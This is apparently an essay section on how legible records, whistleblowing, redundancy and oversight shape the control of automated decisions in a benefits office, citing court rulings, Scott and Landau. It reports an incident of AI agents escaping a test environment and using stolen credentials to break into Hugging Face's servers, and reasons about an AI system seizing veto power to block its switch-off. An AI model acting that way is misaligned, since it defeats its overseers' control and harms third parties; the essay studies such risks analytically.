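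Written reasons can make a decision traceable to its maker, provided they are the real ones. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might help to show how different data would have changed the result, which is close to what an auditor does when she replays a claim with one fact altered. If a company pleads trade secrecy, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The ruling fills a gap seen in the court's earlier SCHUFA case, where OQ could not find out which facts had lowered her score. Written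 reasons also show why a particular person got a particular outcome, which no register can.

Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 100 claims a month. If one in five of those claimants realises there was a mistake, and one in ten of those who realise appeals, the office receives two justified appeals a month. If clearer letters help three in five to realise, it receives six, which is still few enough for staff to treat each as bad luck. The office also has to count successful appeals by reason and by software version, and send the figures to somebody who can stop the system. In Michigan, claimants did appeal, and by the time auditors looked, the agency had been losing most of the appeals against its decisions.

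Staff can report a problem before a victim notices it. An EU directive from 2019 requires organisations with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel, and prohibits retaliation against people who use it or go to the authorities. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But the directive covers only reports about breaches of the law, and an officer who reports that her colleagues follow the score in 98% of cases may not be describing a breach, at least before the oversight duties take effect.

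British regulators have enforced whistleblower protection against a powerful executive. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 under the Senior Managers Regime for trying, in 2016, to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior employee. Reporting channels also come closest to having evidence that they speed up detection. Organisations with one found fraud sooner in ACFE's study, though that correlation doesn't prove that the channels were the reason, and employees recognise fraud more easily than a gradual loss of authority.

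### A dispute about who may talk to an outside evaluator

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in the outside evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

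OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its work required a high degree of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few other details.

Korbak wrote that the reason he was given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that what OpenAI had told people about the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff spoke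 freely about safety.

A company needs to protect some information, even from an evaluator it has invited in, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule with good motives. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without knowing what the three shared and what the policy allowed. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. A colleague deciding whether to raise a concern with METR has just seen three people lose their jobs, and has the same incomplete information as everyone else.

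In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, people become much more likely to stay silent as the burden of speaking grows, so a dismissal could keep many people quiet, whatever the reason for it. To make the risk easier for staff to judge, OpenAI and the evaluator could agree in writing, before an investigation starts, what staff may share, who settles doubtful cases, and that nobody will lose their job for staying within those limits. The benefits office could do the same before its next audit.

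## Can a more legible organisation be easier to mislead?

The logs, registers and named owners described so far are meant to protect an organisation that is at risk because people cannot read it. Some of the best-known work on bureaucracy suggests that making an organisation easier to read also carries risks.

### What the form leaves out

Scott wrote *Seeing Like a State* largely as a warning about this. To make something readable from the centre, officials have to leave most of it out. A land-tax map shows the borders of each field but not what grows there or how hard the soil is to work. Averages leave out variation. A farmer rarely has an average harvest, and Scott traces many rural tax revolts to fixed demands on people whose income rose and fell. Robodebt made the same mistake by averaging wages that varied.

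Scott's larger concern is practical knowledge, which he calls *mētis*, a Greek word. People acquire it by doing something for years, and often cannot put it into words. Scott retells the story of a doctor who was unusually good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not explain how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks before the three of them realised that he was noticing a slight tremor of the eyes. Scott thinks such knowledge matters most when people have to judge quickly, from early signs, whether things are going well or badly.

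The invented benefits office needs that kind of judgement. An officer with fifteen years' experience may feel that this month's refusals are odd long before any figure shows it. Her form has no box for recording that feeling, and after she retires, the office may have nobody left who would notice.

Organisations depend on knowledge that isn't in their manuals. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow every regulation exactly and the work almost stops. Workers at the equipment maker Caterpillar did this by returning to the engineers' official procedures, which were slower than the ones the workers had devised. Software built from the manual alone would lack the workers' improvements.

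The damage may also take a long time to appear. When German foresters replaced hardwoods with spruce, the roots of the first generation followed the deep channels the hardwoods had left. By the second generation the soil had compacted, and the roots stayed shallow. A benefits office that has just bought a scoring system is like the first planting, because officers who learned the job without the score still catch many of its errors. The system therefore seems to the director to work.

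Clear records can even help somebody take control. In the Mekong Delta, French colonial rule brought title deeds that most Vietnamese farmers could not read. The Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters who handled the paperwork could make great fortunes, and some became landlords of whole villages whose people believed the land they had cleared was common. "What was simplifying to an official was mystifying to most cultivators," Scott writes. French officials could read the register but could not tell from it how their own intermediaries had used it.

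Scott still sees a need for government records. The same simplifications made public health measures and poor relief possible, and he calls them vital to welfare and freedom. In his account, simplification led to the great disasters only when combined with an overconfident faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. Hunches can also be wrong. In the Dutch childcare affair, officials' suspicion of whole groups of parents caused much of the harm.

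Another objection, which the economist Brad DeLong made in a reply to Scott for Cato Unbound (2010), is that people the state cannot see may still be controlled by someone local. The sixth-century emperor Justinian could not see what happened in the countryside, but this did not free the tenants of Flavius Apion, a landlord who also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. Apion's armed men beat tenants who displeased him. Similarly, if a ministry cannot see how its benefits office works, power may go to a supplier or an ambitious manager rather than to the officers or claimants.

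### Overlap and vetoes

Managers can also make an organisation easier to read by removing duplicate work. The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy.

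Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on American defence procurement, quotes Landau's argument that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". Landau regarded every plan as an experiment, and wanted organisations to run competing strategies at the same time but separately, so that each could serve as a control for the others. On this view, the benefits office should permanently keep one team that decides claims without the score. An efficiency consultant would probably recommend closing that team, but its decisions would let the office keep measuring what the score changes.

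Landau's argument about error also applies to influence. Suppose a refusal needs the agreement of three units, and an AI system has a one in ten chance of controlling each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it can force a refusal is then 0.1%, compared with 10% if one unit decided alone. But the chance that it controls at least one unit, and can therefore block a refusal, rises from 10% to about 27%. Requiring several units to agree is therefore a good defence against a system that pushes decisions through, but a poor one if each unit can also veto a proposal to switch the system off.

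The 0.1% figure also depends heavily on the three units being independent. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and the aviation community considered it impossible for all three to fail together. In 1989, debris from a broken engine disabled all three. *When failure is an option* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads to imperfect predictions about how redundancy will work in practice. If the three units in the example use the same language model, and a flaw in it has a 2% chance of giving control of all three at once, the chance of a forced refusal rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

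Unlike machine parts, people may also make less effort when they know there is a back-up. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a former head of department recalls that documents sent round a long list of reviewers sometimes came back with glaring errors, apparently because everyone assumed somebody else would read them carefully. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) points out that earlier analyses could not deal with this problem because they treated agencies' behaviour as fixed. His model lets agencies choose how hard to work and want different things from the politician they serve. Overlap therefore protects the benefits office best when each unit has to give its answer before seeing anyone else's.

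### An office that software could run

Suppose the benefits office puts every letter, rule and past decision into one clean database. An auditor can now trace a claim in minutes. But an AI system could also use the database to learn how the office makes decisions, and then do most of the work with little help from the staff.

A historical parallel is Thomas Jefferson's plan to divide the American West into identical squares. Scott observes that officials could register land on such a grid from a distance while knowing almost nothing about the place. He also suggests testing how well a confusing neighbourhood is protected from outside control by asking whether a stranger would need a local guide. For the benefits office, the equivalent test is whether software could handle a month's claims without anyone's help.

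This argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on analogy. Disorder is also becoming a weaker defence, because language models can work through scanned letters, rambling emails and call transcripts that an auditor could not finish reading in a fortnight. A muddled archive may therefore hinder auditors more than the AI system they are checking.

### Fewer failures, or fewer that anyone hears about?

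Niu, whose history of Chinese chancellors appeared earlier, also used statistics to test whether fewer AI failures become public when administrations are more digital, as would be expected if such administrations absorb their mistakes internally. Niu compared ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, had at least one incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory measure was the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are. The analysis compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a steady trend, and matched each year's incidents with the previous year's index, which left 80 observations.

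More digital services were associated with a lower chance of any recorded incident. On an index from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that chance (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). With only ten countries, the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The 95% confidence interval for a 0.1 rise runs from a fall of about 21 points to an increase of about one.

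As a check, Niu used a conditional logit, which uses only data from countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. Six countries qualified, giving 48 observations. The coefficient, on a different scale, was −6.337 (standard error 3.190), which is significant at the 5% level. This suggests that the direction of the result doesn't depend on the type of model, but the check reuses part of the same data, so it adds little independent evidence.

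Digital services had no clear relation to the number of incidents per head (−0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu infers that they affect whether any failures come to light, but not how many there are once some have. Niu describes this result as covering only cases where an incident was recorded, but the table lists all 80 observations. They cannot all have had an incident, because the main analysis would then have had nothing to explain, so it is unclear how much this result supports the inference.

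The data are also less informative than they appear. The UN publishes its index only every second year, so an annual series must repeat or estimate the missing values. The incident database covers only publicly reported failures, and it includes those of private companies. A country's result could therefore change because a newspaper hired a technology reporter or a driverless car crashed, even if nothing changed in its ministries. A steady trend also accounts poorly for a sudden surge of attention to AI, like the one after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

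Even if the relation is real, states with better digital services may make fewer mistakes. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out, because an administration that hides its failures would leave the same clean record as one that has none. Niu replies by citing Robodebt and the Dutch affair, which both happened in highly digital states and did harm for a long time before the public took much notice. These cases show that a state can do serious harm while its record looks clean, but they don't show that digital services kept the public from noticing. In both countries, officials also continued after clear internal warnings.

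Researchers could separate the two explanations by auditing a random sample of automated decisions in each country and comparing the errors they find with those already made public. Niu calls the statistical work a plausibility probe, which is fair. It gives researchers a reason to do these audits, but it is weak evidence that digital states hide more of their failures.

### Using AI to make an office more transparent

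Schmitz and Bryson argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) that AI need not make government more opaque. They worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as able to bear it. In their view, ethics sinks result from choices about how to design and buy technology and how to organise the people around it. A government that chose well could use AI to keep fuller records and become more transparent.

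They set three conditions. First, clear and just lines of accountability must lead to human beings who have some freedom to decide and a reason to fear punishment. An officer who takes the blame for a score she could not realistically have rejected does not meet this condition. Second, people must be able to verify that the system's output is correct and appropriate. Third, AI must not damage either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, carrying out the law faithfully and providing long-term stability.

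The condition about verification is the hardest for the benefits office to meet. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check what goes into a system and what comes out without understanding how it works, and that this will always be feasible as long as bureaucracies take in readable laws and produce readable results. Their example is a system that marks where two documents disagree. A reader can quickly confirm that each marked point is a real disagreement, but to find one the system missed, she would have to read both documents in full. A risk score is even harder to check, because nothing on the officer's screen shows whether 0.81 should have been 0.4. The office could check its scores with the blind comparisons described earlier, but it would have to pay for the staff time.

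Schmitz and Bryson also accept some of the objections to their argument. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle, and AI could reduce that variety. A government that relies on a single system is exposed if the supplier goes bankrupt, loses interest or uses the dependence as leverage. Transparency could also help a malicious government force its officials to conform. Schmitz and Bryson therefore suggest testing, before a malicious government takes office, how quickly it could turn the system against the constitution.

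### Legible to whom?

Part of this dispute arises because people use "legible" with different readers in mind. Scott already pointed to this in his Cato Unbound essay when he contrasted local and official names. The streets of medieval Bruges confused strangers, but anyone who grew up there could find their way. The benefits office also has several kinds of reader, including managers, staff, outsiders such as auditors and claimants, and software.

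Scott warns mostly about making work legible to managers at the expense of staff. If fixed codes replace the officers' notes, the director can compare thousands of claims, but an officer who picks up a colleague's file no longer learns that the colleague had doubts. The worry about a clean database is about legibility to software. Niu fears that outsiders will be unable to see failures in a well-run digital administration, and proposes more legibility as the remedy. A system that selects documents would have to log the ones it found but left out, with a code for the reason. Schmitz and Bryson want officials to be able to check the system and the public to be able to hold those officials to account.

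These positions are more compatible than they seem. The office could keep free-text notes for its staff, publish appeal results for outsiders, and limit which software may read its files. Landau's case for overlap doesn't require illegibility, since two teams can work separately and both keep good records.

Overlap does conflict with the demand for clear lines of accountability. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts a dispute from the early 1940s in which the political scientist Herman Finer argued that ministerial responsibility depends on clear lines of command and control. Schmitz and Bryson's condition about accountability is close to that view. An office can have both overlap and clear accountability if one person is answerable for each refusal and others check it independently. But if several units can each block a decision, it is hard to hold any one person responsible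 for the outcome, which is the problem of many hands again.

People can also disagree about how much practical knowledge can be captured in writing. The syphilis story supports both sides. Once the doctors had identified the tremor, anyone could learn to look for it, but finding it took two observers several weeks, and few officers will get that much attention. Recording an officer's decision before she sees the score avoids part of the difficulty, because an auditor can compare her judgement with the system's without her having to explain it. This only works while the office still employs people who can judge a claim unaided.

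The distinction also doesn't settle whether to keep records that both an auditor and an AI system can read. Access rules help, but they depend on the people enforcing them, and an auditor may need AI to get through the files herself. Good records still seem the better choice for the benefits office, because capable software may be able to read disordered files that a claimant's lawyer probably couldn't.
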